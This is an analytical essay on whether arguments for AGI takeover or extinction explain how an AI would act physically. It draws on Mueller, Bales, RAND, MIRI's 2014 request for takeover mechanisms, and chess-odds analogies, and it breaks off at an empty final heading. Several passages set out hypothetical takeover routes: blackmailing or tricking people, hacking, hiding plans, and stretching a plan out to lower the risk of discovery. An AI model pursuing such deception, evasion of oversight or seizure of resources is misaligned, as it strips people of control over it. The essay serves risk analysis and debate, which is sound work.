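# Do arguments for AGI's transformative impact explain how it would act in the physical world?

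## What the arguments claim and what acting in the physical world involves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Many researchers and executives believe that either would transform the economy, take power away from people or end human life. Their arguments are mostly about how capable AI could become and what goals it might have, but their conclusions are largely about the physical world, where someone or something has to move matter.

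Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems "usable in essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Later definitions differ on whether AGI includes physical abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure a mind, not the quality of its actuators (the parts that move things) or sensors. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has spoken of "pretty much any cognitive task", a phrase that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes for seeming to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google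 DeepMind, include motor control in their list of abilities and define it as the ability to control a body or robotic actuators. But an AI could presumably show that ability in a simulator without having a physical robot to control.

On any of these definitions, the means of moving things has to come from elsewhere. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more explicit about where in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it has every interface that a person working remotely has, so it can order materials, give people directions, and control existing robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world may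 limit the AI.

Arguments that AGI would change the world by being better at thinking usually rest on the human example. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), which goes on to challenge the value of general intelligence, states the argument clearly. People used general cognitive ability to settle deserts, tundra and oceanic islands, and modern medicine, farming and industry all grew out of accumulated problem-solving. On this view, general intelligence is a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner acquire others. Since it did so much for one species of primate, far more of it should have far greater effects. The human example is good evidence that thinking matters, but weaker evidence of what thinking can do on its own, because the people in that history also had hands and lived among others who did.

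In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence in terms of two kinds of work, predicting what will happen and steering events toward some outcome. One of their examples is Stockfish, a program that steers chess games toward checkmating its opponent. If steering is part of what the word means, then greater intelligence already implies greater effect on something. A hostile review, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, complains that this "smuggles their conclusion into the definition". The complaint has some force, though the definition leaves open how far any particular machine can steer. Stockfish chooses moves better than any person, but it still needs someone to move the pieces on a wooden board.

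### Three claims that need different amounts of physical capacity

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 and signed by more than 71,000 people, mentions economic obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of control and possible human extinction in a single sentence. These are separate claims, and an argument for one can fail to support another, even though someone worried about one may well worry about the rest.

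Of these claims, the claim that AI will transform the economy requires the least physical action, at least in its modest form. Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Contracts, code and accounts can be delivered as files, so this could happen without new robots. In a stronger version, the output of houses, medicines and machines grows many times over, and someone or something must make them. We can't tell whether that will happen from a high score on a test of cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measure of AGI does not directly predict automation or how AI spreads through an economy.

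Takeover means AI systems gaining control that people can no longer take back. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in the journal *Science*, lists "an irreversible loss of human control" among the risks of autonomous AI. Physical capacity matters to whether the loss is irreversible, because people can cut the power to a data centre. An AI that means to keep control must therefore be able to stop them, or leave them unwilling to try. It need not do the world's physical work itself, since people might go on doing nearly all of it under the AI's direction, much as they have under human dictators.

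Extinction asks for the most. The claim is a live one inside the industry: Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes what it would take in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team set aside whether an AI would try and asked only whether it could succeed. They concluded that it would need four things:

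- an objective of causing extinction;
- control of the key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

The last item follows from the number of people who would survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would therefore have to keep acting against isolated communities after the society that maintained its hardware had begun to collapse. The team also could not rule out extinction by heating the planet with very potent greenhouse gases, which would take a few hundred megatons of them. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. According to The Sociable's report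 on the RAND work, the AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots.

### Power over people and power to bring things about

Arguments about AI takeover can slide between two senses of "power", and the difference matters for who does the physical work. Adam Bales (2024), a philosopher at Oxford, separates them in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*. One party has "power over" another to the extent that it can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. Illegitimate power over someone, which Bales calls domination, always disempowers that person, whereas "power to" need not disempower anyone. For example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer may grow rich and so be able to do more, and the patients who recover may also be able to do more.

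A standard premise in the takeover literature is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, since money, materials and technology help with almost any goal. This premise is about "power to", the ability to achieve goals, so it does not follow that people lose anything. Bales points out that an argument that goes directly from this premise to human disempowerment changes the meaning of "power" along the way.

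Bales sees two ways to repair the argument. An AI might seek power over people because their labour is useful, or because they could otherwise shut it down or build a competitor. Or it might accumulate power in a way that leaves people with less, for instance by taking land and resources they need. Both repairs work best for an AI with goals so large that no amount of resources is enough. Bales considers the case for expecting such an AI speculative and the matter unsettled.

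Power over people is also one way to get power to do things, because whoever directs a workforce can use its labour. An AI could get this power without force. Bales notes that it could become wealthy and employ people, who might even benefit, and Amodei remarks in a footnote that AI systems could manipulate large numbers of people "or simply pay" them. How much an AI would want power over people depends on what it can do for itself. A weak system could not gain such power, and a strong enough one would have little use for people's labour and little to fear from them. Bales calls the range between the two, if it exists at all, a Goldilocks zone, in which an AI can overpower people and still has some reason to do so.

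Bales sets extinction aside, but his distinction applies to it. If everyone were dead, the AI would have nobody to have power over, and it would have to do everything through machines, including keeping itself running.

### The chain from decision to upkeep

*Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* is a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. It opens by observing that any takeover scenario needs some mechanism for an AI to get from inside a computer to commanding a lot of physical resources. A route is a proposed mechanism of this kind, a chain of steps from an AI's output to a large physical effect. Every route passes through effectors. An effector is anything that turns a controller's instruction into a physical change, such as a motor, a valve, a robot arm or a person following orders.

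Routes to physical action use different effectors but have the same requirements. The AI has to reach a decision, which takes information about the world as well as reasoning. The decision needs a channel out of the computer, such as a message, a payment or a control signal. An effector at the other end then has to do physical work, using materials and energy that other effectors must have dug up, refined and delivered. Throughout, the AI's own hardware needs upkeep, or the decisions stop. The MIRI post gives an example of a partial contribution it would welcome: someone could take control of a self-driving car over the internet. This example supplies a channel and an effector, but not a way to keep the car charged.

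A small, peaceful example shows how much the later links involve. Suppose an AI manages the data centre it runs on, and one of the site's transformers fails. A transformer here is the heavy steel and copper unit that lowers the grid's high voltage to a level the building can use. The other transformers can carry the load for now, but there is no spare capacity. The AI's goal is to have the failed one replaced.

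| Link | What has to happen | Who or what does it today |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Conclude from sensor readings that the unit is beyond repair; choose a replacement with the right voltage and capacity | Monitoring software and a facilities engineer; an AI could do most of this |
| Channel out of the computer | Order and pay for the unit; book a crane and a crew; agree with the grid company when to cut the supply | Purchasing staff, a bank, the manufacturer's sales desk, the grid company; an AI with email and a funded account could handle the buyer's side |
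| Physical work | Wind the coils, assemble and test the unit, haul it to the site, lift out the old one, connect the new one | Factory workers and their machines, a truck driver, a crane operator, electricians |
| Materials and energy | Supply copper, steel and insulation; fuel the truck and the crane; power the factory | Miners, smelter and refinery workers, power-station crews, and the equipment they run |
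| Upkeep of the AI's hardware | Keep chips, cooling and the remaining power supply working until the new unit arrives, then deal with the next part that breaks | Data-centre technicians, chip factories, grid operators |

Faster thinking helps mainly in the top two rows. A system running at 100 times human speed might finish the diagnosis and the paperwork in minutes, but it would still have to wait for the coils. Better thinking could shorten that wait, for example by finding a used transformer in another city or noticing the fault a year earlier.

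An AI with an email account and a budget could probably get this job done now, since the people in the right-hand column already do such work for pay. The three claims differ in how far AI could continue to rely on these people. A transformed economy could keep all of them, and the open question is how many more transformers they and their machines could make each year. After a takeover, they would have to keep working for an AI they might prefer to switch off, whether out of fear, for good pay or without knowing who had placed the order. After human extinction, machines would have to do every job in the column. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed the people who run the grid and make its processors would destroy the system that sustains it, unless it had first built and tested a replacement. The definition of AGI does not guarantee that it would be self-sufficient,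 which usually means able to maintain itself and grow without any human work.

Do the arguments for AGI's transformative impact explain the links between a decision and its physical effects, and do they have to? Milton Mueller, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), is among the critics who object that arguments about AGI pass over such links. According to a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, it is also an open question whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The MIRI post contains a request to readers for concrete routes to takeover, but also the claim that a lot of reasoning about takeover can go ahead without one.

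## The objection that the mechanism is missing

The strongest form of the objection is in Milton Mueller's article *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, December 2025). Mueller directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that studies who controls the internet and how. He had already made much of the case in a white paper, which the project announced in *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024). According to the announcement, Mueller finds three fallacies in predictions of doom. They are the beliefs that a machine could have general intelligence at all, that machines would have human goals and a human wish to survive, and that superior calculation would bring an AGI "unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions".

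Mueller's objection about power does not depend on his views about machine minds. Someone could accept that a machine might be both generally intelligent and hostile, and still ask how it would gain control of something physical, such as a truck.

### From survival to effectors

Mueller starts with the machine's own survival. Staying in operation is a physical matter, so an AGI that is to survive by its own efforts needs effectors, however intelligent it is. Threatening humanity would take effectors on a huge scale. These would need inputs such as energy and materials, and social systems to provide them. People who predict catastrophe, Mueller argues, assume that all of this follows from intelligence. He says that every one of their scenarios ignores the same questions:

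- Who built the AGI, and who paid for it?
- Where are its parts?
- What powers it?
- How does it connect to anything else?
- What rivals does it have?

For today's AI systems, the answers are mundane. A company built the system with money from investors and customers. Its parts sit in data centres, draw power from the grid or on-site generators, and connect to the world through fibre-optic cable. Several other companies sell something similar. A writer could cover all of this in one paragraph of a scenario. But each answer also involves someone who could interfere. The company can withdraw the model and the utility can cut the power, so the writer also has to explain why neither does.

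The premise that an AGI needs effectors is hard to dispute, as long as it doesn't mean that the AGI must own them, since technicians already keep AI systems running for pay. It is less clear how many effectors an AGI would need to pose a threat. Running a conquered economy takes effectors on the scale of an economy, but destruction may take far fewer, because some things, such as pathogens, multiply on their own.

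The social systems are easy to underrate. A commenter on *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, the 2014 MIRI post, asked whether an AI at the head of a corporation would really control it. A chief executive can negotiate a merger, the commenter wrote, but can't hire a lot of scientists and tell them to start mass-producing nerve gas. Other people enforce the limits on a chief executive's power, and an AI that got the job would presumably have the same power and the same limits.

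The assumption that Mueller attacks does appear in arguments for AI risk. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the case for AI risk in order to look for gaps in it. One step is that power and resources would be more available to AI systems than to people, "because of the AI having far greater intelligence". The post adds, fairly, that a gap may be fillable, and intelligence does help people to get resources. But the step doesn't explain how intelligence would do this for AI systems, or how much it would help.

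### Prices, physical limits and rivals

Mueller also argues that an AGI's expansion would push up the price of the inputs it needed. This is a serious constraint on an AI that buys what it uses. Another commenter on *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* put gross world product at $85 trillion a year and conservatively defined taking over the world as capturing about a quarter of it. An AI that won the entire market in high-frequency trading (buying and selling by computer within fractions of a second) would make only a billion or two dollars a year, at most about a ten-thousandth of that target. Long before it closed the gap, the AI would be bidding against everyone else for copper, land and labour. But higher prices also lead companies to increase supply, for example by opening copper mines. Rising prices would therefore make the expansion slower and more expensive, but they need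 not stop it, particularly if the AI could sell work that people badly wanted.

An AI that seizes its inputs does not pay the market price, but it does have to take the mine and keep it working, which raises the original question about effectors again. Breaking things is easier, but a participant in the same thread observed that damage is far from useful control, citing Stuxnet, malware that allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The attackers could not have used Stuxnet to run Iran's nuclear programme remotely and build weapons with it. So the argument from prices does not apply to seizure, and Mueller needs his argument about effectors to answer it.

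Physical limits are a good reply to the claim that an AGI would be omnipotent, but a poor one to the claim that it would be powerful enough. Landauer's principle, for example, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the roughly 20 watts that a human brain uses would allow about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. One of the 2014 commenters put the brain's computing power at around 10 petaflops, or 10¹⁶ operations a second. Estimates vary widely, but on that one the limit would allow some 700,000 erasures for every operation. Present chips use far more energy than the minimum, so energy does constrain AI now, but the obstacles are engineering and cost.

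Moving matter is similar. Lifting a 50-tonne transformer by one metre takes about 0.14 kilowatt-hours, roughly enough to boil a litre and a half of water. The hard part is getting a crane and an operator there. People have rearranged much of the planet with 20-watt brains, so a great deal is evidently physically possible for a thinker with enough hands and machines.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful argument from limits, which Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote in their review of academic papers on AI and existential risk. He writes that any viable path to better AI "will eventually bump up against resource constraints and the laws of physics". He is probably right, but he is writing about how far AI can improve, and "eventually" leaves open how capable it would be by then.

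Rival AIs are a stronger point in Mueller's favour. An AGI would probably not be alone, and a rival working for the people who already run power stations and police forces would start with far more effectors than an AI acting against them. A sceptic in the replies to *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* expected people to use some AIs to detect the plans of others. This would protect people only if the rivals were roughly as capable as the AI they opposed, noticed what it was doing in time, and were on people's side, since a rival trying to take over the power stations for itself might stop the first AI without making people any safer.

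Rivalry could also put resources into the hands of AI. One reply in the thread suggested that people would hand over resources voluntarily, perhaps to several AIs, to gain an edge over competitors or for fear that competitors would do it first. Another described an AI that publishes its own design, waits for others to build versions with different goals, and then offers to suppress them in return for manufacturing capacity. The offer seems far-fetched, but firms often adopt technology for fear of falling behind. Rivalry may therefore make a gradual handover more likely, even though it makes a takeover by a single AI less likely.

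### Does every scenario ignore the questions?

Bareis and colleagues come closest to testing whether "every" is too strong. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic work, and found 233 items, which they cut to 81 peer-reviewed papers by removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria. Among other things, they asked which material, institutional and economic conditions the papers discuss on the way to an out-of-control AI. Almost none of the papers mention any. Most treat AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities keep growing, and pass over investment, chips, server farms and politics. Thorstad's paper is among the few exceptions.

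This supports Mueller on who built the AGI, who paid and what powers it. It is weaker evidence about effectors, because Bareis and colleagues were asking what AI needs to come about, not what it would act with afterwards. They quote Leonard Dung, who writes that dangerous systems would presumably have to surpass people in some strategically important domains, such as planning, reasoning speed, persuasion, hacking and science. The list includes no machinery, which seems to support Mueller, but persuasion and hacking are ways of using effectors that belong to somebody else, so Dung has at least named a channel for acting in the physical world.

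The 81 papers also leave out the places where people write most scenarios. Bareis and colleagues note an earlier finding that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. The LessWrong forum page *AI Risk Concrete Stories* collects narratives with titles such as *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* discusses how AIs could be dangerous without bodies. Mueller may be right about many of these stories, since a story can name a mechanism and still omit who pays the electricity bill, but his claim goes too far as a description of the whole literature.

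### The same demand from people worried about AI

Some of the people most worried about AI had asked for mechanisms a decade earlier. Katja Grace wrote *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* for MIRI in 2014. She already had Yudkowsky's 2008 story, in which an AI orders custom-made proteins by mail as a first step toward nanotechnology. She wanted others, partly to help with preparation and partly because concrete, plausible doom scenarios would probably motivate people more than abstract arguments.

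Grace allowed routes that led to substantial manufacturing ability instead of control of physical resources. She especially wanted routes that were plausible with technology that normal scientists would expect within 15 years (by 2029), which meant little advanced nanotechnology or quantum computing.

Many readers obliged with scenarios in which an AI made money on the stock market and ordered a factory in pieces from companies that never saw the whole plan, wrote itself into other people's software, or founded a religion. Others objected to the exercise. One called it a request for scary stories and wrote that a real analysis would need at least a couple of pages on the available technology, the AI's energy and hardware needs, and its motives. Without these, the commenter wrote, it was "an underpants gnomes kind of a story", a reference to the *South Park* characters whose business plan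 has a question mark for its middle step.

A parody followed, set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone better than any human clerk, ends up doing all the financial calculations for big companies, and so takes over the world. Computers did take over that arithmetic, without taking over the world. The parody's point was that anyone can write this kind of story about any sufficiently advanced product.

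People at MIRI disagreed about the request. Louie, a member of its leadership, replied that asking for such stories was a waste of time. He thought they gave people a false sense of understanding by drawing attention to vivid but unlikely scenarios. Someone else at MIRI answered that they had specifically asked Grace to write the post.

The complaint that stories prove nothing is correct. A plan with ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, works about 11% of the time, and a well-told story tends to hide how unlikely the whole plan is. One commenter on *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* proposed a rule to keep such stories realistic. The AI may have any skill that some human has had, without mistakes or fatigue, and may use any number of these skills at once. It could do the work of 10,000 genius physicists, but it couldn't be a better physicist than any human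 has been. Under this rule, earning money online and renting more computers seemed feasible, as did each separate step in recruiting a secret organization of human helpers. Yet the commenter admitted that the recruitment plan as a whole sounded like another version of "solve nanotech and then eat the world".

Specific stories have the advantage that people can check them. One commenter suggested that an AI would grow by running a very successful business, as Google had, and added that Google now controlled a very large proportion of the world's computing resources. Others checked this against company revenues, spending on data centres and electricity use. One of them estimated that Google had 2 to 3% of the world's servers, perhaps 4%, and the original commenter conceded that the remark was overstated. The correction was small, but the claim that intelligence brings power seems hard to correct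 in the same way.

A sceptic in the thread proposed a more general check, asking whether the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, could carry out the plan. It has thousands of clever people, enormous computers, secret knowledge of security holes and the law on its side. If the NSA could not take over the world, the plan must depend on something the AI has and the NSA lacks. Defenders of the scenarios noted that the NSA cannot multiply its staff of about 40,000 by taking over computers, and that its agents would go only so far beyond their official mission. The sceptic then considered a biological weapon. Using it on a huge scale would bring down the civilization the NSA depends on, and threatening to use it would work only until other countries combined against the threat. An AI that still needed people would have the same problem.

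Alexander Kruel had raised the subject before Grace did. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, identifies him as the LessWrong user XiXiDu, who published interviews about AI risk from 2011 to 2013. His questions included when AI would be as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. In the 2014 thread, Kruel listed eight posts he had already written. One is titled *AI vs. humanity and the lack of concrete scenarios*, and another raises questions about how AI risk and nanotechnology go together. In five others, he tried to supply the scenarios he said were lacking. Their titles name the deceptive long-term replacement of the human workforce, an elite cabal, social engineering, insect-sized drones and biological warfare.

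### Three versions of the objection

Critics who complain about the mechanism can mean quite different things, and an answer to one version may be no answer to another.

| Version | What the critic holds | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody has said how the AI would act on the physical world | A stated mechanism, or a good reason why none is needed |
| Implausible | People have proposed mechanisms, but these would not work | Evidence that each step is feasible and that the steps fit together |
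| Slow | A mechanism could work, but only over many years | Estimates of how long it would take and what people would do in the meantime |

Mueller mainly objects that the mechanism is missing. His appeal to physical limits is closer to saying that the mechanism is implausible, and his argument about prices mostly shows that it would be slow. Judging by the title of his post on the lack of scenarios, Kruel also objects that the mechanism is missing, but his questions about nanotechnology are about plausibility.

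Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail*, an essay on AI risk, says that people often don't take the subject seriously because it seems implausible. Scenarios contain elements that readers associate with science fiction, such as an AI that develops advanced nanotechnology overnight. The essay's author takes AI risk seriously and considers every critique that rejects it completely to be flawed. The essay recommends writing compelling concrete cases, including some about AIs that are dangerous even without advanced capabilities.

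Some of the judgements of implausibility in the replies to *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* are now out of date. One commenter found it absurd to assume that an AI would "crack protein folding". Six years later DeepMind's AlphaFold could accurately predict the shapes of most proteins, though this is only the beginning of Yudkowsky's route. Another commenter thought it too far-fetched that an AI could understand human motivation and become a skilled manipulator. A third asked how an AI could possibly process three billion human conversations at a time; chatbots now talk with hundreds of millions of people. These doubts were all about cognitive work. Doubts about physical work, such as how many people it takes to maintain the infrastructure that makes new processors, have held up better.

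Slowness matters most where people would resist. AI could take 30 years to transform the economy and still have a transformative impact, but an AI that needed 30 years to build its own robots could be discovered at any point in that time. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see conventional robotic infrastructure and attack it before it was complete. The journalist Timothy B. Lee's doubts about robots, and about AI keeping its own hardware running, bear on both plausibility and speed.

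However, an AI need not hurry. One commenter in 2014 pointed out that a longer plan can carry a lower overall risk of discovery if the risk in each year is small enough. A two-year plan with a 20% chance of discovery each year has a 36% chance of being discovered overall, compared with about 18% for a 20-year plan with a 1% chance each year.

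## The reply that the mechanism need not be named

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would need some way to act on the physical world, but they don't think anyone has to know which one it would choose. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they compare the problem to a match against the chess program Stockfish. Predicting its moves would take at least equal skill, yet "it’s easy to predict that it will win". They argue that as AIs acting in the real world get smarter, it becomes harder to predict exactly what they will do but easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

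The blogger titotal reports in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to the public, compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster at chess. The amateur can't name the grandmaster's winning moves but can predict the loss, so Miles saw no point in discussing the details of the fight.

The argument goes back at least to Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), in which Garry Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. Still, his belief that Kasparov is the better player has content, because he expects the game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, and doesn't need to know where the drive starts, but he can predict the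 destination. To do that, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

Yudkowsky calls this state of knowledge Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The essayist at Nintil suspects it explains why people worried about AI have written so little about how an AI would take over. If an AI will always find a way, including ways nobody has thought of, there isn't much point in listing any.

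The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and quite ordinary. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compared it to a thermostat. We can predict a room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on, because the thermostat switches the heating on and off to reach that temperature. The commenter also pointed out that we expect Kasparov to win because of his track record. The passenger likewise has evidence about the friend who is driving. The friend also needs a car, which Yudkowsky's list takes for granted.

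### What a chess engine has that an AI might lack

Anyone who bets on Stockfish can rely on the fact that it has a long record of beating people, is programmed with all the rules and starts with the same pieces as its opponent. No AI has taken over a country, let alone the world. Defenders can point instead to AI overtaking people in one field after another. That suggests a very capable AI would plan well, but not that good planning would be enough to take over.

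Stockfish knows all the rules of chess, so it can work out exactly what position any series of moves leads to, but nobody can do that for a society. The essayist at Nintil notes that no amount of intelligence helps in guessing a fair coin toss, and doubts that any AI could find a series of odd little actions that would reliably start a civil war in Brazil. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* said more generally that an agent can't control more than it can predict. Another replied that it is hard to know in advance how well a superintelligence could model such complicated systems.

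The thermostat suggests a better reply, because it controls the temperature by measuring and correcting it, without predicting the weather. An AI that could see the results of its actions and adjust would not have to predict very far ahead either, as long as none of its early mistakes was fatal.

Defenders can also argue that the better player's advantage grows as games become more complex. A commenter on *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggested looking at tic-tac-toe, then chess, then go, and extrapolating. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a careful opponent, but go leaves much more room for superior skill, and the real world leaves more still. This is plausible, but the program knows the rules of all three games, whereas in the real world having more options tends to come with knowing less about what each one will do.

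The Nintil essayist rejects a stronger version of Vingean uncertainty, which holds that we can't even conceive of the kinds of action a superintelligence would take, just as nobody in the tenth century would have thought of air conditioning. That example works because people then didn't know the physics involved, whereas we know roughly all the physics that matters here. Surprises are still likely in software. In 2021, the Pegasus spyware took over phones by building a working computer inside the code for an old image format. But the essayist thinks the main steps of a takeover are foreseeable. An AI would gather resources and protect itself, at first by hacking, bribing and impersonating people online. Eventually it would have to give people orders, and probably build robots. If so, defenders can give at least an outline of the mechanism, even if the details would surprise everyone.

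### Playing without a queen

The assumption of equal pieces is the easiest to test, because strong chess players often give weaker ones "odds" by starting without a piece. titotal, an amateur with a rating of about 1100, estimated a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish in an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces until the extra queen decided the game. titotal concluded that some imbalances are too large for any intelligence to overcome, and that people might have such an advantage if they discovered a rogue AI early.

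*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reaches a similar conclusion by calculation. It puts AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, at about 3500 on the Elo rating scale and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. Losing a queen should therefore reduce AlphaZero to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily, since a 1000-point lead means an expected score of 99.7%.

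The machines have done much better in more recent games. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, has versions made for playing at a handicap. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event with prize money at which strong club players and masters had hours to think. Its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an open challenge at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes.

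| Engine and handicap | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish without its queen | titotal | titotal won 9 games out of 10 |
| Stockfish without a rook | titotal | First win after about 50 games |
| Leela without a rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463; 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |
| Leela without its queen, opponent without a knight | Masters and grandmasters; 3 minutes each, plus 1 second a move | Only one player came out ahead, by 20 to 14 |

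According to Leela Chess Zero, a person now needs a rating of around 2400, nearly the strength of an International Master, to break even at blitz when Leela plays without a queen. A grandmaster rated 2500 should expect about 64% of the points against an opponent of that strength. The grandmaster is still the favourite, but the forecast of a lopsided win was wrong, at least for fast games.

Much of the difference comes from how the engines play. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. Leela exploits typical human weaknesses, which it learned from a model of how people play, as *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains. The online data in that post probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap. The Jerusalem result is harder to dismiss, since nobody there won a game with an accuracy score below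 97%.

People do much better when they have time to think. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz games against some of the world's top 50 grandmasters, but only at 2321 in the long games in Jerusalem. A takeover that needed years would give people plenty of time, if they knew about it. One of titotal's readers objected to the idea of early discovery on the grounds that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence.

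We can't infer from these games how much intelligence would offset a given material disadvantage outside chess. An AI would start with few resources of its own. The Nintil essayist remarks that an AI running on a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, however clever it was. An AI would also depend on its human opponents for electricity, which a chess engine usually does not. But people, unlike chess pieces, can change sides, and titotal lists defections, secret information and new technology among the things that would favour the smarter party. Practice matters too. Leela's handicap versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, while an AI that failed in its first attempt to take over might not get a second.

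### Many channels and shared steps

The supplement does name some mechanisms, and blocking one would leave the others available. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI could get people to help it by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. With internet access, it could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do. It could take control of robots, or its developers might put it in charge of some. It might not even need robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

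They add that the belief that AIs are stuck in a box "rests on a failure of imagination", because people don't expect the AI to be even as resourceful as they would be in its place. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks a program can't affect anything outside its computer.

The charge is less fair to Mueller, who asks what the effectors would run on and who would supply them. The list in the supplement mostly covers ways for an AI to get out of the computer and the first effector it would use there. It has much less about materials, energy and the upkeep of the AI's hardware. Someone could imagine all of those ways out and still ask where the copper would come from. A lack of imagination can also lead people to overestimate an AI's power, since it is hard to imagine everything that could go wrong with its plan.

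Having many channels helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose an AI has three independent routes to some large physical effect, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the chance that at least one works is about 49%. Now suppose that every route first needs the same step, which has a 30% chance of success, and that the 20% applies only after that step succeeds. The chance that at least one route works falls to 0.3 × 49%, or about 15%. In general, if a shared step has a chance *s* of success, and each of *n* independent routes then has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is *s*(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

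| Number of routes at 20% each | No shared step | Shared step at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 49% | 15% |
| 10 | 89% | 27% |

With the shared step, no number of extra routes can bring the total above 30%.

Critics have proposed several such steps. titotal lists avoiding early discovery and coping with dependence on people for electricity and servers. The Nintil essayist adds finding enough computing power. An AGI would probably be too large for ordinary personal computers, so it could copy itself effectively only into big data centres, and good security at a handful of cloud companies would make it easier to stop. Carl Shulman, an AI researcher who reviewed the essay, thought an AI could spread itself over many smaller machines more easily than this suggests. Every route to extinction also requires the AI to be self-sufficient first.

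Defenders sometimes describe their case as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things would be enough. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses the word for the narrower claim that AGI could quickly outperform people. Either speed or mathematical ability might be enough for that. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, by the same writer, presents the whole case for extinction as five premises that must all hold, including that early AGIs would not value human survival. Only one of the five is about capability, and it assumes that these systems will become able to kill everyone. A long list of channels supports only that premise.

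Defenders would say that 30% is far too low for the shared steps. An AI that people trusted would not have to hide from them, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI companies might hand over fleets of robots "while congratulating themselves on their boldness". If the probability for the shared steps is 90%, the total for the three routes is 44%. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the shared steps, and naming a fourth or fifth route won't settle that disagreement.

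### Whether the claim can be tested

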